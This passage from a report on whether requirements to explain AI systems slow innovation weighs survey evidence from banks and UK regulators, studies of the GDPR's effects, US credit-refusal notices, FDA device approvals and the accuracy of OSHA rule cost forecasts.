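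The research firm FT Longitude surveyed 300 bank executives in 31 countries in June and July 2026, and 63 per cent said they would consider less transparent AI in return for better performance, as EconoTimes' *63% of Bank Executives Would Trade AI Transparency for Performance* (2026) reports. Willingness to consider a trade is a weak commitment, and the survey's sponsors, SAS and Microsoft, both sell AI. Ten per cent of the executives said their banks already let AI make credit or risk decisions autonomously and at scale, and 76 per cent expected this within five years. Amodei's claim that opacity keeps AI out of high-stakes finance may therefore describe most banks today, but at least some already let AI make such decisions.

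The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, ask firms how well they understand their AI systems. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75 per cent of firms were using AI, up from 58 per cent in 2022. Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags* reported that nearly half of the firms using AI had only a "partial understanding" of it.

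The regulators published their fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), on 26 October 2026. Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026) reports that 86 per cent of firms had adopted AI by then. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, adds that outside suppliers provided 53 per cent of the systems firms considered most important. Only 24 per cent of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, and 81 per cent relied mainly on the supplier's assurances about safety.

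About 100 firms completed the questionnaire, and they described their own understanding, which people often overestimate. The 2024 and 2026 questions differed, so the figures don't show whether understanding improved. But the figures are hard to reconcile with a broad claim that firms refuse to use AI they don't understand.

The survey fits better with the narrower claim that firms keep such systems away from their riskiest decisions. Four fifths of firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2 per cent gave them a high degree of autonomy, and fewer than one in ten expected agents to carry out trades within a year. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself. Opacity could be one reason for this caution, but so could unreliable agents, legal liability and the risk that many programs trading on similar signals would make markets less stable. If opacity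 is the main reason, better explanations should lead firms to give agents more freedom, but nobody has tested this yet.

For the many firms that buy their AI, requiring suppliers to document their systems could be more useful than requiring buyers to explain them. A small insurer cannot explain a model whose maker won't describe it, and at present would have to trust the maker's claim that it is safe. Article 13 of the EU's AI Act will require suppliers to document systems that assess credit or price life and health insurance, but not most trading software, which isn't on the Act's high-risk list.

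## What happened to innovation after rules took effect

Firms don't always do what their managers plan or say in surveys, so economists also measure what firms did once a rule applied. The GDPR is the most studied case because it applied from a single date, 25 May 2018, in some countries and not others. Most studies find that it slowed innovation in Europe or changed its direction, although a few find no harm. But the right to an explanation is a small part of the GDPR, so these studies reveal little about interpretability requirements. Two older American cases, in lending and medical devices, are more informative in some ways.

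### How a rise can count as a fall

Most of the GDPR studies use difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group under a new rule with the change in a group outside it. For example, a study might compare how the monthly number of funding deals changed after the GDPR for European and American start-ups.

| Start-ups | Deals a month before | Deals a month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
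| European | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| American | 100 | 130 | +30 |

The estimated effect is 10 − 30 = −20, or 20 fewer deals a month. If European start-ups had kept pace, they would have closed 130 deals a month, so a researcher would report a fall of about 15 per cent, even though they closed more deals than before.

This calculation assumes that both groups would have followed the same trend without the GDPR. Researchers can check whether they did so before 2018, but nobody can observe a Europe without the GDPR after that date. If American deals grew because of a boom that mostly missed Europe, researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the resulting gap to the law.

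In *Innovation and the GDPR*, a review of this research, Martin and von Grafenstein think that studies have mistaken other changes for effects of the GDPR. Mert Demirer and colleagues found that by 2020 the European customers of one cloud-computing company stored 26 per cent less data than American trends implied. But the gap was widest among manufacturers, which have less use for personal data than software companies do. Investment in AI, which needs a lot of cloud computing, also more than doubled in the United States over those years while it stagnated in Europe, and this may explain part of the gap. A third of the apps in Google's store disappeared around 2018, which another well-known study attributed to the GDPR. But Google was removing low-quality apps at the time, and Apple's store lost no comparable share.

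### What the GDPR studies counted

Researchers have measured innovation using investment, patents and sales. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2021), in *Data Regulation and Technology Venture Investment*, summarise their work on venture deals, in which investors buy shares in young companies. Yoon, Belkhouja and Dau (2025), in *Privacy protection laws, national culture, and artificial intelligence innovation around the world*, counted all AI patents, while Frey, Presidente and Andres (2024), in *Data-Biased Innovation*, used patents to examine whether inventors had moved towards AI that needs less data. Tomić and Dragičević (2026), in *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, studied the GDPR using patents for privacy technology. Blind, Niebel and Rammer (2022), in *The Impact of the EU General Data Protection Regulation on Innovation*, measured the share of German firms' sales that came from new products.

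| Study | Outcome | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | Venture deals a month in the EU, 2014–2019 | American start-ups | 26.1% fewer |
| Yoon and colleagues | AI patents at the US patent office, 2000–2019 | Countries with weaker privacy laws | 10.8% fewer |
| Frey and colleagues | AI patent applications, 2010–2021 | Applicants less exposed to the EU market | 1.6% more that need little data, 1.5% fewer that need a lot |
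| Blind and colleagues | Share of sales from new products, 2011–2020 | German firms that reported no effect | New only to the firm: up 0.9 points. New to the market: down 0.6 points |
| Tomić and Dragičević | Privacy patents at the European Patent Office, 2015–2022 | American applicants | EU up 22.6%, US up 47.4% |

### Fewer deals for start-ups

After GDPR took effect, the number of venture deals for European technology companies of all kinds fell by 26.1 per cent relative to the United States. The researchers' own summary gives this figure, as does the journal publisher's announcement, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). Companies that relied heavily on data had about 31 per cent fewer deals. The 36 per cent fall that people sometimes quote comes from the trade press, in AdExchanger's *Academic Study Shows European Startup Investments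 Diminished in the Wake of GDPR*.

The timing is good evidence that the GDPR was responsible. European and American deals followed similar trends before the EU enacted the law in 2016. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, reports considerably smaller effects between enactment and 2018 than after the law began to apply. The gap was widest in the first six months and only part of it lasted into 2019, so some investors may have paused to see how the authorities would enforce the law.

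After the GDPR took effect, American investors pulled back from EU deals more than EU investors did. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jia, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that Americans led 20.6 per cent fewer deals in the EU, relative to deals in American companies. The fall among EU investors was 13.0 per cent, which could be due to chance. Deals that combined European and American investors became about 37 per cent more likely, mainly because Americans joined deals that Europeans led. Unfamiliarity with the law probably accounts for part of the American fall, since lower start-up profits alone should have discouraged EU investors almost as much.

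The comparison with the United States may exaggerate the loss. If an American investor funds a company in Boston instead of one in Berlin, European deals fall by one and American deals rise by one, which widens the gap by two. But the researchers found a similarly large effect when they compared the EU with countries other than the United States, so this double counting is unlikely to explain most of the effect. Some money also moved within Europe. AdExchanger reports that investments in European start-ups working on privacy and data security rose by 50 per cent after the GDPR was announced.

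### AI patents and a starting date of 2011

Yoon and colleagues' results imply 10.2 per cent fewer AI patents, not the 10.8 per cent they report. Their model uses logarithms and produced a coefficient of −0.108, which they read directly as a percentage. The correct conversion is e^(−0.108) − 1. The same mistake led them to report "approximately 103% fewer" patents in countries with one kind of national culture, which is impossible. The correct figure is 64 per cent fewer.

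A more serious problem is that their "after" period begins in 2011, when the EU's data protection supervisor called for reform of the old privacy rules. They argue that inventors started to adapt then. But the Commission did not propose the GDPR until January 2012, and nobody had to comply with it until more than seven of the nine "after" years had passed. Neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, and American companies led the investment that followed. Europe would probably have fallen behind in those years even without a new privacy law.

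Yoon and colleagues say the result holds when they start from 2016 or 2018 instead. This makes it more credible, though their data end in 2019, less than two years after the law began to apply. In Northeastern University's *AI innovation drops under EU data regulations, researcher says*, Luis Alfonso Dau, one of the three researchers, is more cautious than the headline. He says the team is not calling the GDPR detrimental, because it can be critical for protecting consumers.

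The effect can disappear when the comparison group changes. *The Impact of the GDPR on AI Innovation*, a student thesis by Rydfors, compared Sweden, Germany and the Netherlands with Canada and Israel and found no significant change in AI patents. Yoon and colleagues had excluded Israel because they considered its privacy law as strict as the GDPR. An estimate may miss a real effect of the GDPR if the comparison group includes a country with similar rules, or show a false one if it includes a country with a bigger AI boom.

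Frey and colleagues studied the direction of AI research as well as its volume. After the GDPR, patent applicants with more exposure to the EU moved towards methods that need much less data than deep learning, such as hand-written rules and some statistical methods. The changes were small. According to Martin and von Grafenstein, EU firms' total AI patents also fell by 1.1 per cent. Supporters of interpretability might welcome only part of the move towards methods that need less data. These methods include rules that people can read, but also transfer learning, in which developers adapt a model already trained for another task, and the result is usually still a black box.

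### More new products, but fewer original ones

In a 2019 survey of German firms, 35.0 per cent said that data protection rules had complicated their innovation and 4.7 per cent said the rules had helped. Blind and colleagues followed the sales of more than 6,000 firms before and after the GDPR. Firms that complained about the rules became more likely to launch products that were new to them but already on the market. The share of their sales from products that nobody had sold before fell by 0.6 percentage points, which is large given that such products made up only 1.6 per cent of the average firm's sales. Among firms under 16 years old, the fall was 2.3 points.

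Firms that said the rules had helped them shifted in the same direction. This could support the Porter hypothesis if reorganising their data had shown firms how to improve their products. Martin and von Grafenstein suggest instead that firms altered existing products to make them legal. The survey counted the altered products as innovations, but customers may not have valued the changes.

The comparison group is a weakness because firms sorted themselves into it. Firms that were actively innovating were about twice as likely as others to say the rules got in the way. The method can adjust for a permanent difference between the groups, but not for firms that blamed the rules because their most original products were already selling badly. The GDPR also applied to every German firm in the study, so if it slowed all of them equally, the comparison would show no effect.

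### A study that finds no suppression

Tomić and Dragičević conclude that EU regulation has not suppressed innovation, partly because European patents never fell in absolute terms. That is a weak test, because European privacy patents grew less than half as fast as American ones after the GDPR (see the four numbers above). A more sophisticated comparison, against a weighted mix of the United States and Japan that had tracked the EU before 2018, also pointed to a shortfall, but one that could have been due to chance.

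The order reversed when the researchers counted only patents they called high-quality, meaning those with applicants from more than one country or inventors from at least three. By that measure, privacy patents grew by 70.9 per cent in the EU and 44.2 per cent in the United States. But a team from Paris, Munich and Amsterdam would meet that definition, while one from Boston, Austin and Seattle would not. The faster European growth may therefore reflect more cooperation across borders rather than better inventions.

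The patents are also an odd choice for testing whether the GDPR held back AI, because they cover computer security and cryptography, which the law gave companies a reason to buy. For the AI Act, the researchers counted AI patents, which grew faster in the EU than in the United States, but their "after" period is only 2021, the year the Commission proposed the law. They also estimate that regulation explains about 2 per cent of the gap in research spending between the EU and the United States, but they measure regulation with a general index of product-market rules, not a measure of privacy or AI law.

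The studies contradict one another less than their conclusions suggest. Tomić and Dragičević found that European innovation grew, but it may still have grown more slowly than it would have without the GDPR. The effects of a rule can also appear sooner in investment data than in patent data, because investors can cancel a deal within weeks, while a patent may come from research that began years earlier. The patent studies also used data from different offices, and inventors tend to file at home first, so one dataset better represents American inventors and the other European ones.

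Martin and von Grafenstein expected to find modest effects at most, but concluded that the GDPR has hurt European innovation on balance. The evidence on start-up funding supports that conclusion, at least for the first year or so. The evidence on AI patents is much less certain, with estimates of the effect ranging from zero to about a tenth.

### One right inside a large law

None of these estimates isolates the effect of interpretability requirements. The GDPR also requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data. It limits the reuse of data for new purposes and its transfer abroad, lets people demand deletion, and allows fines of up to 4 per cent of worldwide turnover. These rules apply to almost any company with European customers. A start-up that sells a fitness app, for example, may have to obey them all without ever making the kind of decision that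 triggers the right to an explanation.

Another problem is that the data in these studies end between 2019 and 2022, years before the Court of Justice confirmed that the right existed. Companies therefore had little reason yet to redesign a model to satisfy it.

The pattern of losses also suggests that restrictions on data hurt innovation more than the duty to explain did. Companies that relied on data lost the most funding, and inventors moved towards methods that need less data. In a 2024 survey by Bitkom, the German digital industry association, 52 per cent of companies said the GDPR obstructed their use of AI. About half of those companies said the regulation made it harder to train models on enough data.

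A law's explanation duty could have harmed innovation more than the law as a whole did, if other parts of the law helped. The GDPR may be an example. Cao and Kretschmer, whose study Martin and von Grafenstein review, found that large American financial companies with more European business later invested more in AI, though the sample was only 11 companies. They think the GDPR forced these companies to put their data in order, which AI also requires.

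### Fifty years of reasons for refusing credit

American lending is a clearer case because lenders have never faced a national equivalent of the GDPR's consent rules. They have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its 1976 amendments. The same Act bans discrimination, so the duty to give reasons is not the only rule that could have affected innovation.

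Automated lending grew under this law. Some lenders had used statistical scorecards since the late 1950s, but many relied on the judgement of loan officers. In a 2000 review of the history of credit scoring, the British researcher Lyn Thomas wrote that the Act ensured credit scoring's acceptance. A lender accused of discrimination could defend a tested scorecard more easily than an employee's opinion, and could also use the scorecard to give reasons for a refusal. Fair Isaac introduced its general-purpose FICO score in 1989, and in 1995 the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac recommended that lenders use it.

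Machine learning reached lending decisions much later than other parts of the same banks. In 1992 the company HNC launched Falcon, which used neural networks to detect card fraud, and card issuers adopted it widely. For another two decades or more, many of them still used scorecards to decide who could have a card. The law treats the two decisions differently, in that a bank usually does not have to send the customer a notice of reasons when it blocks a single purchase at a till.

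This difference fits the claim that a duty to explain slows AI, but it has other possible causes. A bank often learns within weeks whether a payment was fraudulent, while a borrower may take years to default, so engineers can test and retrain a fraud model much faster than a credit model. Discrimination law also makes lenders cautious about unfamiliar models. And lenders may have gained little by switching to complex models, since simpler ones often predict almost as well on loan records.

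Online lenders were among the first to switch to machine learning. Upstart, founded in 2012, built its business on it, and still has to give reasons to the people it refuses. In 2019 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published results from Upstart's own tests, in which its model approved 27 per cent more applicants than a traditional model, at average interest rates 16 per cent lower.

The duty to give reasons also changed what some companies built. In 2018 the credit bureau Equifax announced a neural network for credit scoring that could produce reasons for a refusal. Its engineers had constrained the network so that each characteristic could push the score in only one direction, so more missed payments could never improve an applicant's score. Equifax would have had much less incentive to do this work without the duty, but a simple count of new lending models would not show that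 effect.

Lenders and officials have said the duty makes lenders hesitant to use AI. In 2020 officials at the bureau wrote that uncertainty about how AI fitted existing law might be slowing its adoption, especially in lending decisions, and they singled out the notice of reasons as an important issue. A 2021 market study by FinRegLab, an American research organisation, found that machine learning was spreading in credit cards and personal loans, and that a central concern for lenders was how hard complex models are to understand. Mortgage lenders moved more slowly, but many depend on the scores and software that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accept, so the duty to give reasons cannot explain the whole difference.

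Nobody can trace exactly how machine learning spread through lending, because lenders do not have to publish which models they use. Researchers also lack a comparison group, since the duty to give reasons covers consumer lenders throughout the country. Lenders adopted machine learning despite this duty, though it may have been one of several causes that delayed adoption by several years. A stricter duty, such as one to explain how each factor affected a decision, might have caused a longer delay.

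### The first medical device of its kind

In a 2017 study, the economist Ariel Dora Stern measured how long the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took to approve high-risk medical devices, which need its approval before they go on sale. The first device of a new type took 34 per cent longer than later devices of the same type. The extra 7.2 months implies a total of about 28 months instead of 21. Stern estimated that such a delay adds at least 7 per cent to the cost of bringing a device to market.

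Stern found that approval times had little to do with how novel the technology was. Approvals were considerably faster once the FDA had published objective guidelines on what it wanted to see. Small companies were also less likely to be first with a new type of device, perhaps because they could least afford to wait.

The study doesn't prove that guidelines caused all of the improvement. The FDA tends to write them after it has examined a few devices, and its reviewers would probably have become faster with experience anyway. Regulators are also limited in how much they can help the first company, since they may not know what to ask for until they have seen its product. The study doesn't cover interpretability, but a bank that brings its supervisor the first explanation of a new kind of credit model could face a similar delay, and its competitors would benefit from whatever the supervisor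 learned.

### Does uncertainty do more harm than the rules?

Some people conclude from evidence like this that uncertainty about rules does more harm than the rules themselves. Uncertainty can cause delay even when it does not raise the expected cost. Suppose a product will earn €4 million before compliance costs, and a new duty to explain will cost either €1 million or €5 million, with equal probability. A company that launches now and commits to paying either cost can expect a profit of €1 million. If it waits until the regulator decides, it can launch only in the cheaper case, where it earns €3 million. Its expected profit from waiting is half of that, €1.5 million, so it waits. If the cost were certain to be €3 million, the company would gain nothing by waiting and would launch at once.

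The same example shows that clear guidance speeds up innovation only when companies can afford to comply. If the regulator announces that the duty will definitely cost €5 million, the company drops the product even though the uncertainty is gone.

Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about which problem matters more under the GDPR. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, blames uncertainty and a cautious compliance culture, particularly in Germany. He points out that the law already makes generous allowances for research, but many organisations are too nervous to use them. At one European public institution, economists had to limit their automated collection of prices from websites in case they also picked up personal data from product reviews. Martin, a political scientist, thinks the rules themselves restrict data too much and legislators should loosen them.

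The evidence partly supports each view. The larger retreat by American investors fits von Grafenstein's view, and about 80 per cent of German companies in Bitkom's surveys call legal uncertainty a key challenge. But 44 per cent of the companies that said the GDPR obstructed their AI also said it gave them legal certainty, so clearer wording alone would probably not satisfy them. A study of medical registries in Finland also supports this conclusion. The GDPR, with its broad principles, did not reduce research that used the registries, but a more specific Finnish law on reusing health data did.

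No study has separated the two effects for a duty to explain. The American officials' remarks on lending suggest that the wording of such a duty matters a good deal, and a regulator can clarify the wording without weakening the duty. Postponing a rule, as the EU has done with Article 13 of the AI Act, gives companies more time but does not by itself clarify what they must do.

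## What occupational safety regulation did to costs, jobs and technology

Several famous workplace safety rules cost much less than expected, and the best study of safety inspections found no sign that inspections destroyed jobs. But other rules cost more than forecast or never worked as intended. Supporters of safety by design often argue that employers called safety rules unaffordable, then obeyed them for a fraction of the predicted cost, and that AI companies will do the same. That comparison is imperfect because explaining an AI model differs in important ways from fitting a guard to a machine.

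*No Brakes, No Speed*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, compares AI agents to steam boilers. In 1905 a boiler exploded at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. The state passed an inspection law in 1907, and in 1914 American mechanical engineers published a boiler code that states later adopted. The blogger argues that steam power grew afterwards because factory owners and insurers could trust boilers they had not built, and that AI agents should likewise need an independent certificate before anyone runs them. But steam engines already supplied most of the power in American factories by 1900, so the history supports this argument less than the post suggests. The blogger also asks for certified containment and monitoring, which a company could provide for a model it cannot interpret.

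In *A false dichotomy*, Mike Robinson, chief executive of the British Safety Council, credits Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 with cutting workplace injuries and deaths by almost 80 per cent, and wants equally firm rules for new technology such as drones. But many British workers also moved from mines and factories to safer jobs over the next fifty years, so the Act can't account for the whole fall.

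The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) uses the example of workplace safety more cautiously. It lists America's workplace safety regulator alongside those for cars and medical devices. It recommends that manufacturers show a system is safe before it comes into wide use, instead of leaving regulators to investigate accidents afterwards, and this recommendation doesn't depend on the rules being cheap.

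### Vinyl chloride and cotton dust

Factories make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas. In 1974, after workers who handled the gas died of a rare liver cancer, the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the legal exposure limit from 500 parts per million of air to 1, averaged over a shift.

Employers had predicted that the vinyl chloride standard would be disastrous. The Cry Wolf Project's *OSHA Vinyl Chloride Standard Quotes*, a collection by campaigners who want to discredit such predictions, includes the plastics industry association's statement that none of its members could operate under the limit government scientists had recommended. Some of the statements concerned an early proposal to allow no detectable vinyl chloride, which was stricter than the final rule. But another statement, which rejected any limit below 50 parts per million on economic grounds, was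 plainly wrong.

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995), a review for the US Congress, reports that the industry complied fully within 18 months, although OSHA had allowed seven years. The most credible forecast put the cost at about $1 billion, but companies spent between $228 million and $278 million. They mostly did what OSHA had expected, such as fixing leaks, improving ventilation and automating work. Within a year they also had a new "stripping" process that OSHA had not foreseen, which improved plastic production and reduced workers' exposure to the gas.

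The billion-dollar forecast came from OSHA's own consultant, who submitted it after the public hearings, so few people had a chance to check it. Others besides employers also expected trouble. After a federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1975, the Environmental Law Reporter's *OSHA Standards for Vinyl Chloride Plants Upheld* warned that the decision could have a serious economic impact and that the judges had dealt "almost cursorily" with whether companies could comply.

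Cotton dust causes a lung disease in textile workers. In 1978 OSHA cut the dust limit for yarn-making from 1,000 micrograms per cubic metre of air to 200, and set looser limits for other work. It expected compliance to cost textile companies $280.3 million a year, but they spent about $82.8 million. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, the share of workers with crippling respiratory disease fell from 20 per cent to about 1 per cent.

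OSHA assumed in its forecast that companies would add covers and ventilation to their old machines. Many instead responded to foreign competition by buying or rebuilding machines that worked faster and gave off less dust. A mill that would have bought the new machines anyway got much of its dust control almost free. The low cost therefore depended on the industry already having reasons to modernise, and the next industry to face a rule may not have them.

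### What "feasible" means in American law

The law gives OSHA a reason to forecast high costs. The agency must protect workers' health from toxic substances "to the extent feasible", a phrase the Supreme Court interpreted in two cases.

In the 1980 benzene case, the court struck down a rule that cut the limit on benzene, a chemical that can cause leukaemia, from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had not first shown that the existing limit left workers at significant risk. Justice John Paul Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a glass of chlorinated water clearly wouldn't be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from petrol vapour might well be. OSHA reissued the stricter limit in 1987 with better evidence of the risk.

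In the 1981 cotton dust case, textile companies argued that OSHA also had to show that a rule's benefits justified its cost. The court disagreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done", and held that Congress had already decided to put workers' health ahead of other considerations.

A rule therefore has to be technically and economically feasible. OSHA usually treats a limit as technically feasible if most plants can meet it in most operations most of the time. A limit is economically feasible if the industry as a whole can survive the cost, even if some companies close. To defend a rule in court, OSHA needs evidence about equipment that already works, so it tends to price familiar measures such as ventilation and leave out cheaper methods that nobody has proved. Overestimating the cost doesn't put the rule at risk in court as long as the industry could bear the higher figure. Some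 of the gap between forecast and actual cost therefore comes from cautious forecasting and doesn't show that employers exaggerated.

### Eight forecasts compared with what happened

The Office of Technology Assessment checked eight of OSHA's rules in this way. For some rules, it looked at only one of the affected industries.

| Rule | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Vinyl chloride, 1974 | About $1 billion in total | $228–278 million |
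| Cotton dust, 1978 | $280.3 million a year | $82.8 million a year |
| Lead in smelters that recycle scrap, 1978 | $150 million in equipment | At most $20 million, with most plants still over the limit |
| Ethylene oxide in hospitals, 1984 | $23.7 million a year | Somewhat more |
| Formaldehyde in metal foundries, 1987 | $11.4 million a year | About $6.0 million a year |
| Grain dust, 1987 | $41.4–68.8 million a year | Cost unknown; few or no closures |
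| Sensors on power presses, 1988 | $49–77 million a year, with savings of $182 million | Almost no one used them |
| Platforms for cleaning tall buildings, 1989 | Net saving of $1.7 million a year | Between a saving of $0.6 million and a cost of $0.4 million |

The lead rule was cheap because smelters did not comply with it. OSHA cut the limit on airborne lead from 200 micrograms per cubic metre to 50, but in 1994 most plants still exceeded the old limit. They relied on respirators, protective clothing and washing facilities instead of cleaning the air. OSHA had counted partly on a new kind of smelter, but the only American company that used it went bankrupt. The price of lead also collapsed, and many small smelters closed under the combined cost of OSHA's rules and environmental ones. Workers still ended up with much less lead in their blood, partly because of the hygiene measures and partly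 because there was less lead in the wider environment.

Hospitals spent more than forecast on controlling exposure to ethylene oxide, a gas that sterilises equipment, partly because many reduced exposure far below the legal limit. Their managers did so because they worried about the gas's long-term effects and about lawsuits. The rule didn't require that extra spending, so the overrun is only weak evidence that OSHA underestimated the cost of compliance.

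Employers had argued in six of the eight cases that a rule would be unworkable, but the outcome gave that argument much support only for the rule on lead. The reviewers chose mostly controversial rules, however, and they caution that these eight do not represent all of OSHA's work.

### Why forecasts miss in both directions

*On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) compared government forecasts with costs measured afterwards for a larger set of 25 environmental and workplace rules. The forecast of total cost was too high for 12 rules and too low for 6. But for rules from OSHA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), forecasts of the cost per unit were too low about as often as too high.

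Both findings can be true because total cost also depends on how many firms act. Suppose a regulator expects 1,000 machines to need a $2,000 guard, at a total cost of $2 million. If only 600 machines get one, because the rest already had guards or because their owners ignore the rule, the total is $1.2 million. The regulator's forecast of the total was far too high, even though its price for a guard was right. The rule also made only 600 machines safer, so people who cite low totals as good news should check whether the benefits shrank too.

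Companies' complaints also push the cost forecasts up. Companies object when a draft estimate is too low, and the agency corrects it, but they have little reason to object when it is too high. By contrast, Harrington and colleagues write, governments usually underestimate the costs of stadiums and weapons because the agency and its contractors both want the project to go ahead.

Regulators do miss or underestimate some costs. The EPA left the costs of handling items such as batteries and fluorescent lamps out of its estimates for several hazardous waste rules, and later exempted those items, saving an estimated $200 million. In the formaldehyde case, OSHA considerably underestimated what ventilation would cost the foundries that chose it, but the total cost was still low because most foundries switched to a resin that gave off less formaldehyde. Economy-wide models also suggest that environmental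 rules cost society 30 to 50 per cent more in the long run than firms spend on compliance, because higher prices in one industry affect others.

Later evidence suggests the bias is modest. In *Retrospective Analysis of U.S. Federal Environmental Regulation*, Morgenstern (2018) made 34 comparisons for environmental rules and found only a slight tendency to overestimate costs and a similar tendency to overestimate benefits.

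OSHA's forecasts of lives saved were worse. Seong and Mendeloff (2004), in *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections of the Benefits of New Safety* Standards, examined six rules and found that OSHA appeared to have overestimated the deaths prevented by every one. For a 1990 rule on electrical work, it started from 235 deaths a year, when the true figure was probably nearer 135. It then estimated the share that the rule would prevent by multiplying four percentages:

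89% × 75% × 73% × 85% ≈ 41%

These were the share of injuries the rule covered, the share due to working practices, the share of workers who would get training, and the share of injuries not caused by human error. The last makes little sense, because the rule consisted mainly of training, which is supposed to prevent human error. Deaths fell by almost half between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, but the timing suggests the rule was not the main cause. OSHA's overestimates were largest for rules that relied on training.

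### Random inspections in California

Cost forecasts are a poor guide to effects on jobs, and a simple comparison of inspected and uninspected firms would be misleading. Inspectors often visit after an accident, so inspected firms tend to be more dangerous to begin with. Injuries also tend to fall after an unusually bad year, even without an inspection.

Between 1996 and 2006, California's safety regulator avoided this problem by inspecting some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar ones that inspectors had not visited. The study counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can look like an increase in accidents.

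Inspections reduced firms' injuries by 9.4 per cent and the cost of their injury claims by 26 per cent. The improvement seemed to last at least five years. Levine (2012) gave the estimates for the firms' growth in testimony to Congress the same year.

| Outcome | Effect of an inspection | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Employment | +2.7% | −0.5% to +5.8% |
| Total pay | +0.5% | −2.0% to +3.0% |
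| Sales | +0.2% | −8.4% to +8.8% |

This is good evidence that inspections did not cause large job losses. The sales estimate is much less certain, since the data are compatible with a fall of 8 per cent. About 4.4 per cent of inspected firms and 5.6 per cent of the others did not survive until 2006, a difference that could be due to chance.

Levine estimated that each inspection saved employers and their insurers between $98,000 and $197,000 over five years. Direct insurance costs account for only about $33,000 of the savings. The rest comes from an insurer's survey in which executives guessed at indirect costs such as lost production. Levine also didn't subtract what firms spent making their workplaces safer.

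The study is less like a randomized trial than its title suggests. A US Department of Labor review rated its evidence of cause and effect as "moderate" because the researchers did not know which firms were in the pool from which the regulator randomly chose inspection sites. They had to choose the comparison firms themselves, though they showed that the two groups had followed similar trends before the inspections. Several older studies without random selection found that inspections had no effect on injuries.

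Both groups of firms had to obey the same safety rules, so the study measures the effect of enforcing existing rules. A factory that had bought expensive guards years earlier could be in either group. For AI, the study suggests that checking whether lenders follow existing rules need not reduce employment, but it is only indirect evidence about the cost of a new rule.

### The productivity slowdown

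The best-known evidence against the optimistic view is the economist Wayne Gray's 1987 study of 450 American manufacturing industries from 1958 to 1978. Productivity grew more slowly in industries that OSHA and the EPA regulated more. Gray estimated that this regulation might account for about 30 per cent of the slowdown in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1970s.

Part of such an effect comes from how productivity is measured. Suppose a factory makes 100 parts with $100 of labour and materials, and a rule then requires it to spend another $2 on dust control. Its measured productivity falls by about 2 per cent, because it now needs $102 to make the same parts. Healthier lungs don't count as output, so the measure would fall even if the rule were well worth the money. The cost is still real, since the $2 could have paid for something else.

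In *OSHA, EPA regulations, and productivity in U.S. manufacturing industries*, Banerjee (2013) repeated the analysis with data up to 2005. The effects were smaller or less certain in later periods, which fits the idea that firms pay most when they first adjust to a rule. Unlike Gray, Banerjee found a larger effect for environmental rules than for OSHA's. Spending on pollution control seemed to lower measured productivity without making the workers and machines used in production less efficient.

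The economist James Robinson reached a much gloomier result in 1995. According to the Independent Institute, an American think tank that generally opposes regulation, he found that by 1986 environmental rules had left manufacturing productivity about 11.4 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been. Firms' direct spending on those rules was just over 1 per cent of the value of their goods. Either the hidden costs were about ten times the direct spending, or the estimate also included other problems in heavily regulated industries, such as the 1970s oil prices that hit steel and chemicals hard. It is difficult to separate the two by comparing whole industries.

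These studies measure the combined effect of many rules, while the Office of Technology Assessment examined rules one at a time. Most rules could be affordable individually and still slow an industry down together. A bank that must explain its credit model also has to obey rules on privacy, discrimination and capital, so even an inexpensive explanation requirement would add to a larger burden.

### Can a rule pay for itself?

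The Porter hypothesis is that well-designed rules can prompt innovations that offset the rules' cost, so a rule might cost less than it seems to. The business scholar Michael Porter proposed it in 1991 for environmental rules. He argued that pollution is often wasted material, and that managers who have never had to look for the waste may not know how much money they are losing.

Many economists doubt this, because a company that could save money by changing its methods should not need a law to make it do so. Defenders answer that managers have limited time and overlook some ways to save. Researchers therefore distinguish a weak version of the hypothesis, that rules prompt some innovation, from a strong version, that the innovation more than covers the cost of complying.

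The weak version has reasonable support. In 1997 Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that American industries spent more on research after their environmental compliance costs rose, though they didn't produce more patents. The Office of Technology Assessment found that four of the eight rules it examined led to better technology. Besides the stripping process, the improvements included new products that foundry resin makers could sell abroad and hospital sterilisers with built-in exposure controls at little extra cost.

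None of these cases proves the strong version. Textile companies gained faster machines, but foreign competition also drove them to modernise, and nobody calculated whether the gains from the rule alone exceeded $82.8 million a year. Smelters gained almost nothing from the lead rule. In AI, the neural network that Equifax designed to produce reasons for credit refusals is a good example of the weak version, but it is not known whether the network earned back its cost.

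### Five ways to protect a hand

Safety engineers rank protective measures in a "hierarchy of controls", with those that depend least on people's behaviour at the top. A power press, for example, stamps parts out of sheet metal and can crush the hand of the worker who feeds it.

| Level | What the factory does | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Elimination | Redesigns the product so that it doesn't need the stamped part | May be impossible once the product is on sale |
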